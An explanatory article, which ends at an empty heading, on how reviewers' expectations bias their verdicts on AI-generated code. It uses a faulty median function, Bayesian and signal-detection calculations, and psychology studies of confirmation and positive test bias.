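# Reviewer bias when judging AI-generated code

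## What does a reviewer decide when judging AI-generated code?

Reviewer bias in judging AI-generated code is the effect of a reviewer's expectations on their verdict about whether the code is correct. AI-generated code is code that a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) has written, with or without a person directing it. The reviewer reads or runs the code and decides whether to accept it. Two equally skilled reviewers can disagree about the same twenty lines because one expected the model to get the task right and the other expected it to fail.

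The problem is older than language models, but it matters more now that checking code takes up a larger share of programmers' work. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi et al., 2026) describes programming as moving from writing solutions to evaluating them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird et al., 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at one large software company. Of those who answered the question, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. These are self-reports from a single company, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers.

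### How code review works

A review starts from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. It may be a formal document, a bug report or one sentence typed to a chatbot. The author prepares a change meant to meet the specification and submits it, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed change that somebody reviews before it becomes part of the main code base. The reviewer sees the added and removed lines next to each other, along with a title and a description. They read the change, perhaps run the code, and leave comments. The author then revises the change, and the two repeat these steps until the reviewer is satisfied or somebody abandons the change.

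Review tools let a reviewer choose from a few outcomes. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and "approve" means that the change is ready to merge, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists the possible decisions as accept, reject and rework, and neither list includes a separate option for "correct".

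In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) observed ten experienced reviewers thinking aloud through 25 reviews from their own work queues, from opening each pull request to approving it, commenting or requesting changes. In 23 reviews, they gathered context from the description, the linked issue and earlier discussion before reading the code. They read small changes from top to bottom. With larger ones, they started with the easy parts or the core of the change, or split it into pieces. They tested the change themselves in only four reviews, for instance by checking a function's output in a terminal. Eleven reviews ended in a request for changes, nine in comments and five in approval.

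While building context, the reviewers pictured the solution they expected and the one they would consider ideal, then compared the submitted code with both. Nobody could review code without some such picture. Expecting a particular solution is different from predicting whether the code will be correct, but reviewers may confuse the two in practice, since it is easy to assume that code works when it resembles the solution they had in mind.

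Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues report that in some reviews, which stayed shallow, reviewers relied on outside signs such as passing tests or other reviewers' expertise. "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI", one participant said, meaning continuous integration, the automatic builds and tests that run on each change. A reviewer who does this decides how much to check before knowing whether the code is correct.

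### Why correctness rarely shows on the page

Suppose that someone asks an AI system for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and gets this:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list, divides its length by two, drops any remainder, and returns the element at that position. Python counts positions from 0, so in a list of three the middle element is at position 1.

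| Input | n//2 | Function returns | Usual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| [1, 2, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [0, 0, 100, 100] | 2 | 100 | 50 |

The function returns the correct median for any list of odd length. A list of even length has two middle elements, and the function returns the upper one, which exceeds the usual median by half the gap between them.

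The three lines look correct. They are tidy, they sort before they index, and most people remember the median from school as roughly "take the middle element". A reader sees the fault only by thinking of an even-length list, working out what the code does with it, and knowing what it should have done. Code is correct only if it handles every input the specification allows, and a reader checks a few of them at best.

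Judging a change is harder in a real code base, because the change can do its own job and still break something elsewhere. Developers told Newman and colleagues about AI-assisted changes that were subtly incorrect but showed the usual signs of correctness, such as passing tests. One described a fix that solved the reported problem but would also have changed how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had been merged. In the survey, 27% of respondents said they found subtly incorrect code in at least half of their reviews. 40% said it had become more frequent since AI-assisted authoring began, while 26% said it had become less frequent.

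Whether code is correct also depends on what was requested. The Python documentation describes averaging the two middle values as the common method, which is what "usual median" means here. But Python's *statistics* module also has a function named median_high, which returns the larger of the two middle values and suits data that can be ranked but not added. If the request had been for median_high, the three lines above would be right on all four lists in the table. Professional benchmarks can have a similar ambiguity. OpenAI examined benchmarks built from open-source pull requests and found that problem descriptions, merged code and tests do not always match, so code can satisfy the description and still fail the tests. In what follows, the person who asked for the median wanted the usual one, so the function is incorrect.

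### Four judgements that look alike

A reviewer who says "this is fine" may mean any of the following:

- the code does what the specification requires;
- the code is good enough to merge;
- the code is well written;
- whoever or whatever wrote it is competent.

A reviewer judges correctness only when deciding whether the code does what the specification requires. Studies of reviewers often measure some other judgement, or a mixture of judgements, and it is a mistake to read those results as verdicts on correctness.

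Some organisations separate these judgements in their procedures. At Google, a change needs three kinds of approval. A fellow engineer confirms that the code does what its author says and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the code agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with certified "readability" in the programming language confirms that the style follows the company's practice. One person often fills all three roles, so the judgements are more separate in the procedure than in the reviewer's thinking. Google also says it values review more for keeping code understandable as the code base grows than for checking correctness. Consistent with this, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that about 15% of the changes resulting from code review affect what the program does, while the rest concern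 things like structure and documentation.

Reviewers may decline to merge code even when it is correct. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-generated pull requests, most of which had passed a coding benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 "golden patches", the human-written changes that the projects had merged for the same kind of problem. They accepted only about 68% of the golden patches but rated around 85% as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. METR takes this as a sign that personal taste affects the final part of the decision. If every request for changes meant that the code was incorrect, about a third of the golden patches would have been faulty, which is hard to believe of code that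 the projects had merged, though a few may have had faults.

METR partly addressed this problem by asking reviewers for the main reason behind each refusal: the change fails at its core function, breaks other code, or is of poor quality. Only the first two reasons concern correctness, and a study loses that distinction if it just records whether each change was accepted or refused.

Reviewers have long judged the author as a shortcut, understandably. Developers told Newman and colleagues that they set the depth of a review partly by the author's seniority, expertise and past record. One said he used to go easier on colleagues whose code typically worked, but now had to give every pull request the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he could not tell how much the named author had engaged with the code. A reviewer can be right to think well of the author and still not know what the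 function returns for [1, 2, 3, 4].

The median function shows that the four judgments can differ. It is incorrect, but most reviewers would call it well written, and a project that only ever passes it lists of odd length might reasonably merge it. The model that produced it may be excellent at programming in general.

### Two ways of being wrong

A reviewer makes a false accept by judging wrong code to be correct, and a false reject by judging correct code to be wrong. Accepting the median function is a false accept. If the request had been for the larger middle value, rejecting the function would have been a false reject.

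A false accept lets a fault into the software, where users may find it months later, while a false reject leads someone to rewrite working code and perhaps introduce a fault. Rejecting code for its style is not a false reject, because the reviewer isn't claiming that the code doesn't work.

Describing a reviewer's accuracy requires both the false accept rate and the false reject rate. A reviewer can avoid all false accepts by rejecting everything, or all false rejects by approving everything, without reading any code. A reviewer, whether a person or a model, can also do badly on both. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers, warns that a model may often accept correct solutions but still reject many other correct ones and accept faulty ones.

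### Where the expectation comes from

Several things can lead a reviewer to expect good or bad code, and the results of an experiment that manipulates one may not apply to the others.

The reviewer may have already predicted whether the code will be correct. A programmer who has watched a model fail on edge cases all week thinks "this will be wrong" before opening the file. If they say so or write it down before judging, it becomes a stated expectation that the code can confirm or contradict.

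A label on the code can also influence a reviewer's judgment. An AI label is a notice that an AI system wrote the code or helped to write it. It identifies the code's origin but not its quality, so anything the reviewer infers about quality from the label comes from experience or prejudice. Khojah and colleagues put such labels on code that people had written, which separates the effect of the label from any real difference between human and machine code.

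Reviewers may also receive instructions or remarks from other people, such as a manager who says that the new model hardly makes mistakes or a colleague who says to watch out for it. In METR's study, the maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI system had written a change. They were told that the changes had passed an automated grader, because the old versions of the projects could no longer run their usual tests. This fairly strong remark may have made them readier to believe that the code worked, but the study cannot show whether it did because it had no comparison group without the remark.

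### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Zhou and colleagues describe cognitive biases as systematic deviations from rational judgment. Two of these biases recur in research on people who review machine output.

Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. It can push a reviewer's verdict in either direction, depending on whether they initially believed the code was right or wrong.

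Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. It only makes reviewers more likely to accept code, and it can result from haste or habit, even if the reviewer has no firm belief about the code.

Both terms describe how a person reaches a verdict, and a poor process sometimes produces the right one. Zhou and colleagues observed 14 students and professionals programming with AI tools and classified 48.8% of their 2,013 actions as biased. They classified the actions by what participants did and said, using categories such as instant gratification, so the figure doesn't estimate how often anyone accepted wrong code or rejected correct code.

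### Two reviewers and one function

A reviewer who trusts the model might look at the median function, see the sort and the middle index, and try [1, 2, 3]. It correctly returns 2. To be thorough, she tries [5, 9, 7, 1, 3], gets the correct answer of 5, and approves the code. Both tests were sound, but both lists had odd length, and the function cannot fail on such lists, so the second test added almost nothing to the first.

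A distrustful reviewer opens the same file. He notices that the function has no comment and no special handling for an empty list, remembers that AI systems often mishandle edge cases, and marks it incorrect. His verdict is right, because the function doesn't average the two middle values properly, but he hasn't named an input for which it returns a wrong number. The missing comment doesn't affect whether the code is correct. The empty list is closer to a real objection, but Python's own median function also raises an error when the list is empty. If the model had averaged the two middle values properly, he would have had the same reasons to reject the function, and his verdict would have been a false reject.

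Even if the trusting reviewer tries the decisive test, [1, 2, 3, 4], and sees 3, she can still excuse the result because some definitions of the median do take the upper middle value. To settle the question, she needs to know the result that the specification requires for that input, from whatever source (programmers call this source a test oracle). Here the specification requires 2.5, so 3 is wrong.

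## When is an expectation evidence, and when is it a bias?

A reviewer who has found many faults in one model's code should need stronger evidence that the model's next function is correct, as with a colleague who has a poor record. This expectation is evidence about the code, even though it comes from outside the code. It becomes a bias when it changes how the reviewer interprets what is in the code. Probability theory gives a fairly exact way to tell the two apart.

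### Bayes' rule for a piece of code

Statisticians call the probability that a reviewer gives to the code being correct before reading it the prior, and the probability after reading it the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that the code is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of this evidence if the code is correct ÷ chance of it if the code is wrong)

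Suppose that on a quick read, correct code looks right 90% of the time and wrong code looks right 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but wrong code can look right, as the median function did. If the code looks right, the reviewer should multiply the odds that it is correct by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. If it looks wrong, he should multiply those odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or one sixth.

Suppose a distrustful reviewer has found that a model gets four functions in ten right. His prior is 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. If the code looks right, the odds rise to 3 to 2, a probability of 0.60. A trusting reviewer, who works with a model that gets nine in ten right, starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.95.

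| Prior | Posterior if the code looks right | Posterior if the code looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The two reviewers read the code in the same way and updated their odds by the same factor. They still disagree, but neither has made a mistake if each prior fits the source's record. If they are judging the same model on the same kind of task, at least one prior is wrong, but the error is in the prior, not in how they read the code. Stronger evidence would bring them closer together, which is one reason to run tests.

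Disagreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence of bias. The same evidence moves both reviewers in the same direction in this simple case, but not always in more complicated ones. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that two ideally rational people can disagree more after learning the same facts.

A probability is not yet a verdict. In a review of research on biased interpretation of evidence, the psychologist MacCoun (1998) separates the judgement of how likely something is from the standard of proof, the probability a person demands before accepting it. The standard should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. For code, his formula becomes:

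standard = cost of a false accept ÷ (cost of a false accept + cost of a false reject)

If the two errors are equally bad, the standard is 0.5, so a reviewer should accept code that is more likely correct than not. The trusting reviewer would accept the code even when it looks wrong, because the probability that it is correct is still 0.60, so reading it cannot change her verdict.

If a false accept is nine times as bad as a false reject, the standard for accepting code rises to 0.9. The trusting reviewer then accepts code that looks right and rejects code that looks wrong. The distrustful reviewer cannot accept code after one reading, however it looks. Starting from 0.4, he would need four independent checks that all came out well, which would take him to about 0.94. Two readings by the same person on the same afternoon are hardly independent, so in practice he would need another kind of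 check, such as running the code.

MacCoun limits this defence to verdicts. When one error would do more harm than another, that can justify reaching a different verdict on the same evidence, but not judging the evidence itself to be stronger or weaker.

### Counting the same doubt twice

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) examines that second kind of difference with a mathematical model of confirmatory bias (also called confirmation bias). The people in the model update their beliefs sensibly, except that they sometimes mistake new information that contradicts their beliefs for support. They don't know that they do this.

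A reviewer might accept an unfamiliar but valid way of writing a loop from a trusted colleague, but think it's a mistake when it comes from a model he distrusts.

Let the distrustful reviewer misread 30% of the code that looks right as looking wrong. Out of 1,000 functions from his model, 400 are correct and 600 are wrong, and they fall into these groups:

| What the code shows | What he sees | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
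|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks right | Looks right | 252 | 168 | 60% |
| Looks right | Looks wrong | 108 | 72 | 60% |
| Looks wrong | Looks wrong | 40 | 360 | 10% |

The reviewer rejects all 580 functions that look wrong to him. Using Bayes' rule, he estimates that each has a 10% chance of being correct, but 148 of them, or about 26%, are correct.

He has counted his doubt about the model twice. He first used it to set the prior of 0.4, which was legitimate. The doubt then produced some of his "looks wrong" impressions when he read the code, and he treated those impressions as independent confirmation of it. If he knew about this habit, he could correct for it by giving his "looks wrong" impressions less weight. Each should multiply his odds by about a half (0.37 ÷ 0.72) instead of a sixth, which brings him to the true 26%.

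More checks do not necessarily help. Suppose the biased reviewer makes ten independent checks of a correct function and keeps misreading results at the same rate. An unbiased reviewer would typically see nine good results and one bad one, and would be more than 99% sure that the function was correct. The biased reviewer sees about six good and four bad, and is only about 6% sure. Rabin and Schrag prove more generally that people with this bias are overconfident in whichever hypothesis they favour, and may become nearly certain of a false one.

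The model also works in the other direction. If the trusting reviewer misreads 30% of the code that looks wrong as looking right, she accepts 58% of the wrong code instead of 40%. All the added mistakes are false accepts, which are harder to notice because nobody rewrites approved code.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The distrustful reviewer let through fewer wrong functions, 168 instead of 240, so someone could defend him as merely strict. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, can test that defence because it measures how well a reviewer distinguishes correct code from wrong code separately from how readily he accepts code in general.

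The theory pictures each piece of code as giving the reviewer an impression of quality somewhere on a scale. Correct code tends to give higher impressions than wrong code, but the two overlap, so he picks a cut-off and accepts everything above it. Let H be the share of correct code that he accepts and F the share of wrong code that he accepts. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

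The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the typical impressions from correct and wrong code, so it is 0 for a reviewer who guesses. The threshold is 0 when the cut-off lies midway between the two impressions, positive for a strict reviewer and negative for a lenient one.

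A reviewer who reads the signals as they are and accepts whatever looks right has an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.40. The misreading lowers these to 0.63 and 0.28. The table also includes a reviewer who reads the signals as well as the first but raises his cut-off until he also accepts only 63% of correct code.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, accepts what looks right | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
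| Unbiased, stricter cut-off | 0.63 | 0.11 | 1.53 | 0.44 |
| Misreads 30% of "looks right" | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.13 |

The strict reviewer and the misreading reviewer each reject 148 of the 400 correct functions, but the strict one accepts only about 69 of the 600 wrong functions, compared with 168 for the other. Strictness changes only c, while misreading also lowers d′ from 1.53 to 0.91, with no compensating benefit.

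Suspicion can also make a reviewer read more carefully and find real faults that he would have missed. If careful reading cuts the share of wrong code he accepts from 40% to 20%, while he still accepts 90% of the correct code, his d′ rises to 2.12. Suspicion can therefore raise sensitivity, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the reviewer responds to it.

These calculations assume that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real reviewers. Besides confirmation bias, skimming and inexperience with the programming language also lower d′.

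### Is it fair to check suspicious code harder?

Most reviewers who distrust AI-generated code would say they read it accurately and just check it more carefully. A philosophical argument supports them up to a point. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Thomas Kelly asks whether it is unreasonable to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. He starts from experiments in which people on opposite sides of a dispute read the same mixed evidence and then disagreed more than before.

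Kelly uses Cebes, a character in Plato, to contrast two ways of resisting an argument. Cebes is confident that people do not have immortal souls, and Socrates offers him an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, and he does not look for it. In the other, the same expectation leads him to study the argument closely, and he finds a real equivocation. Both versions of Cebes keep their opinion because of what they believed beforehand, but only the second can give a reason that would convince someone who disagreed with him.

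A reviewer who rejects a median function because "AI code always gets something wrong" is showing bias. If his suspicion leads him to run the function on [1, 2, 3, 4] and it returns the wrong result, he has evidence against the code, and it counts just as much as if an admirer of the model had found it.

Kelly treats how long to spend checking as a practical question. A person with a plane to catch may sensibly stop early, but their schedule doesn't affect how confident they should be in what they have read. He also points out that scientists spend more effort on observations that don't fit an accepted theory than on those that do, and few people think this is unreasonable. By the same reasoning, a team with two hours for reviews may sensibly spend most of that time on the source with the worse record.

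One objection is that uneven checking makes a person's conclusions depend on the order in which evidence arrives. A reviewer who sees a model's worst output in the first week may scrutinize everything that follows, while a colleague who sees its best output first may approve the rest with little checking. They then hold opposite views after seeing the same functions. Kelly replies that the two no longer have the same evidence, because evidence includes the flaws and alternative explanations a person has thought of, and the suspicious reviewer has thought of more of them. The order affected which evidence each reviewer collected, but each may still be judging that evidence correctly.

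The reply works, but Kelly accepts that it has a drawback. People who know they search harder on one side also know that their evidence leans to the other, and he says they should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited. He compares them to someone who hears about a man named Leopold only from a person who passes on the bad news and withholds the good. The listener can reasonably believe the reports until learning about the filtering.

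Suppose that human and AI authors both produce faulty code 20% of the time. A reviewer finds half of the faults in human code and, because he looks harder, 90% of the faults in AI code. He will record a fault rate of 10% for human code and 18% for AI code, and every fault he records will be real. If he bases his expectations on those records, he will expect AI code to be faulty nearly twice as often as human code, although the true rates are equal, and will check it even harder. To correct for this, he has to estimate how many faults he misses, for instance by checking a random sample of human code as hard as he checks AI code.

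*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) observes that Kelly bases his view on a comparison between selective scrutiny and simple dogmatism. Almost anything looks reasonable compared with dogmatism. For a reviewer, it is more useful to compare selective scrutiny with checking both sources equally hard. Whether it is still reasonable by that comparison depends on whether time is short and whether the reviewer corrects his records afterwards.

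A harder case is a reviewer who doubts the evidence itself. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the best-known experiment on this subject, with 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies with opposite results and gave a higher rating to the one that agreed with them, regardless of its method. The psychologists accepted this in itself, arguing that a study that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely to be flawed. But they objected when the students then used the favoured study to strengthen the belief that had made them favour it.

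Kelly thinks that even the first step is mildly dogmatic, since it lets the earlier evidence devalue the rest. But under Bayes' rule, a reviewer who is nearly sure that a function is correct and sees it fail one test should consider that the test may be wrong. If he weighs both possibilities together, the order of the evidence won't affect his conclusion, because the same factors give the same product in any order. The failed test must still lower his confidence in the function somewhat. He can't dismiss the failure because he is confident in the function, and then become more confident because he has seen no failures that count.

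Experiments on scientists show how hard it is to tell from the outside whether an expectation is acting as evidence or as a bias. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) gave advanced science students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then had them judge research reports of high or low quality. The students rated reports that agreed with their beliefs as better research, and the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. Bias would produce this result, but so would careful reasoning, because a stronger prior gives more reason to suspect a contrary report.

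In a second study, Koehler asked parapsychologists and sceptics of extrasensory perception to judge a report of a telepathy experiment. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he contacted 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied, and varied both the quality of the experiment and its result. Each side gave better ratings to results it agreed with. MacCoun remarks that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, but the evidence for this is weak because, according to the blog post, the difference was only marginally significant. The better experiment did not draw significantly fewer negative comments than the worse one, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on expert review.

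Kelly's best support comes from an accident in an earlier experiment. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results, and found them strongly biased against results contrary to their own views. The manuscripts also contained an unplanned but technically relevant typing error. According to MacCoun, reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice it. Their suspicion led them to a real mistake that reviewers who liked the results more often missed.

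### An experiment that separates the cases

None of these experiments could say how often the participants' beliefs led them to a wrong verdict, because nobody had an answer key for whether the claims were true. Code is easier to study. An experimenter can establish beforehand which pieces are correct, and can then vary the label and the correctness independently:

1. Collect pieces of code, half of them correct and half wrong, and confirm which is which without asking the reviewers.
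2. Put an AI label on a random half of each group and a human label on the rest, whoever actually wrote them. Swap the labels for half of the reviewers, so that every piece appears under both.
3. Ask each reviewer for a verdict on correctness alone, leaving style and willingness to merge for separate questions.
4. Work out H and F, and from them d′ and c, for each label.

If d′ is the same under both labels and c is higher under the AI label, reviewers demand more of AI code but read it equally well. If d′ is lower under the AI label, the label makes them worse at telling correct code from wrong code, through misreading or careless checking. If d′ is higher, they read AI-labelled code with more care, as Kelly's second Cebes would. An experiment that varies only the label and uses only correct code can show that the label changes verdicts, but it cannot distinguish these three cases.

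A shift in c alone may still be excessive. Under the assumptions above, the best threshold for a reviewer with prior p, when both errors are equally bad, is:

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

With a d′ of 1.53, the best c is about 0.26 for a prior of 0.4 and about −1.43 for a prior of 0.9. In the experiment, the label doesn't predict correctness, because half of the code under each label is correct. Reviewers don't know that unless someone tells them, and they may sensibly apply what they have learned at work. The experimenters should therefore tell one group the true proportions before it starts. If that group still sets a higher threshold for AI-labelled code, and has no reason to think either kind of error is worse for AI code than for human code, past experience no longer justifies the difference.

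Such an experiment would need roughly 160 verdicts on correct code and 160 on wrong code under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in d′ from 1.53 to 0.91 at the 5% significance level. Twenty reviewers judging 32 pieces each would supply just enough verdicts if they were all independent. They aren't quite, because some reviewers are better than others and some pieces are harder, so a careful experimenter would recruit more reviewers. It is also safer to estimate d′ for each reviewer before averaging, since pooling strict and lenient reviewers makes the group look less sensitive than its members are.

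### What a prior about AI-generated code could rest on

A reviewer who reads code well but starts with an inaccurate prior still reaches bad verdicts, so it matters where the prior comes from. The reviewer needs to know how often code from the same source is correct on the same kind of task. Published comparisons of human and AI code mostly measure related quantities instead.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) made the largest recent comparison of human and AI code in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They took human-written functions from more than 34,000 open-source projects, had AI coding assistants write each function from its description, and compared the two versions. The assistants were OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, and the comparison covered 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. The AI versions were about half as long and had about half as many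 branches. Human code had more of the problems typical of old, much-revised software, while AI code had more simple, repetitive problems, such as unused parameters.

Whether AI code was less secure than human code depended on the language. In Python and Java, the AI models' code had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, human code had more of the high-severity memory problems. Expecting AI code to be less secure would therefore be reasonable when reviewing Python but doubtful when reviewing C.

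All of these results come from static analysis, in which a tool scans the code for suspicious patterns without running it. An unused parameter triggers a warning but may not change what the program returns, while the faulty median function could pass such a scan. The figures are therefore better evidence about risk and untidiness than about the share of functions that do what somebody asked for.

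Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. Their tools found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. A reviewer would be wrong to take two thirds as the fault rate of AI code in general, because the researchers drew the tasks from a collection they had chosen for being especially prone to such problems.

Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found that some reported improvements in quality while others reported risks. Quality varied with the wording of the request, the detail of the specification and the skill of the developer using the tool. A single quality estimate for "AI code" would average over all of these. A reviewer who knows that an experienced colleague wrote a precise specification should base their expectation on that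 instead of the average.

The best prior for most reviewers is probably their own team's record of the same model on similar tasks, provided someone has checked every author's code for correctness with equal care. Such records start small, so early estimates are uncertain. If four of a model's first ten functions were correct, a reviewer who began with no opinion should estimate about a 42% chance that the next one is correct, but the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. If the next twelve functions are all correct, the estimate should rise to about 70%. A reviewer who still estimates 40% is no longer relying on the record, unless they can explain how the last twelve functions were different.

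## How does an expectation change the search for errors?

Reviewers choose much of the evidence behind their verdicts. They pick which inputs to run and which lines to study, interpret ambiguous lines, and decide when they have seen enough. An expectation can influence each choice. A reviewer can therefore judge every result correctly and still approve the faulty median function, because none of those results could have exposed the fault.

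### Which inputs does the reviewer try?

The best-known experiment on how people choose tests used numbers instead of code. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to name the rule only when they felt highly confident.

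The rule was "numbers in increasing order", but most students guessed something narrower, most often "increasing by two". A student with that guess might try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. Any set that increases by two also fits the rule, so no number of such tests could show that the guess was wrong. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have shown it, because that set fits the rule but does not increase by two.

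Only six students named the right rule at the first attempt, while 22 named a wrong one and one never named any. Wason also compared the sets with the reasons the students had written down. The ratio of sets that conflicted with a reason to sets that agreed with it averaged 1.8 to 1 among students who were right first time and about 1 to 4 among those who were wrong.

The trusting reviewer of the median function was in the same position when she tested it only on odd-length lists, perhaps because "median" brings to mind a list with an obvious middle element.

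Many psychologists took Wason's result as proof of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that the students were following a more general habit, which they call the positive test strategy. People test a guess by looking at cases that should have the property in question if the guess is right. Whether such a positive test can expose a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Here are their examples for someone who guesses "increasing by two":

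| Real rule | Can a set that fits the guess expose the mistake? | Can a set that breaks the guess expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No | Yes, 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Yes, 1, 3, 5 | Yes, 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes, 1, 3, 5 | No |

Wason deliberately designed his task to match the top row. If the real rule were "consecutive even numbers", a student who tried only sets that didn't fit the guess would never discover the mistake. Advice to "look for disconfirmation" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean trying cases that should lack the property or trying the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong, and only the second is always good advice.

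Klayman and Ha also work out which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake when the tester doesn't know how the guess relates to the truth. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose that the guess covers about the same share. A negative test looks at a case that should lack the property. Then:

chance that a positive test exposes a mistake = chance that a negative test does × (1 − p) ÷ p

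If p is less than one half, positive tests are the better choice. Klayman and Ha think this covers most real investigations, because people usually try to explain uncommon things, such as a disease.

A fault in code often affects few inputs. Suppose that a function fails on 5% of inputs, and a distrustful reviewer has a theory about which 5%. If the theory is fairly good, perhaps 81% of the inputs he suspects will fail, compared with 1% of the rest. He is right to test the suspected inputs first. But the remaining inputs are so numerous that they account for 19% of all the failures, some of which may come from a different fault, and he will miss them all if he tests only the inputs he suspects.

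The trusting reviewer expects the median function to work on every list, so every list is a positive test for her, and many would expose the fault. If she chose three lists with random lengths, all three would miss it only about one time in eight, assuming the two middle values differ in every even-length list. She can keep testing lists that ought to work, but she needs to vary them more.

Running inputs that should work is therefore a poor way to test code under two conditions. The inputs that come to mind may share a feature that hides the fault, as odd length does here. Or the program may do something it shouldn't on inputs the reviewer hasn't considered. For example, a median function that should raise an error for an empty list but returns 0 could still pass every test on a list with numbers in it.

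Positive tests work much better against a program that does less than it should. If the median function had left out the sort, it would have returned 7 instead of 5 for the trusting reviewer's second list, [5, 9, 7, 1, 3].

### Do software testers have the same habit?

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with varying expertise checked whether software did what it was supposed to do. Participants tended to test only the functions the specification explicitly described. Greater expertise and a fuller specification reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

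In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. Testers showed positive test bias in every condition, and errors in the program sometimes made it stronger. In a second study, testers thought aloud while they worked, and their remarks suggested they took their hypotheses from the specification.

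*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review of this research, reports about four tests meant to show that the program works for every one that challenges it. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and tested against it.

A four-to-one ratio does not show that the testers missed more faults than they would have with another mix. It could even be sensible for some programs under Klayman and Ha's analysis. These experiments varied expertise, specifications and errors, but not what the testers expected of the program, so they show a default habit. Expecting good code would plausibly strengthen that habit, since someone who thinks a program works has little reason to imagine how it could fail, but this is an inference.

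*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), which maps research on the subject, reports that confirmation bias in testing increases the number of defects in released software. That causal wording may be too strong. The 2010 workshop proceedings of the Psychology of Programming Interest Group (PPIG) describe an analysis that related confirmation bias among developers at a telecommunications company to the density of defects in their code. Such an analysis cannot rule out that weaker programmers both choose worse tests and write more faults.

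The same researchers tested 88 people, from four companies and a graduate programme, for confirmation bias. Those with low bias were notably good at logical reasoning and testing hypotheses, regardless of their experience or the size of their company. This fits only loosely with the finding that expertise helps testers, unless the relevant expertise is knowing how to test an idea, which people don't necessarily learn from years of programming.

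Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task that suggests what such teaching might include. Tweney and colleagues kept the same rule but called sets that fitted it "DAX" and all other sets "MED". Participants used fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the task much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and looked for positive examples of each.

A reviewer could do the same by trying to describe two groups of lists, those on which the median function works and those on which it fails, and giving an example of each. To find a list on which it fails, she has to ask how a list could differ from [1, 2, 3], and length is one of the first things she could change. We don't yet know whether this works as well for code as it did for numbers.

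### How does the reviewer read the lines?

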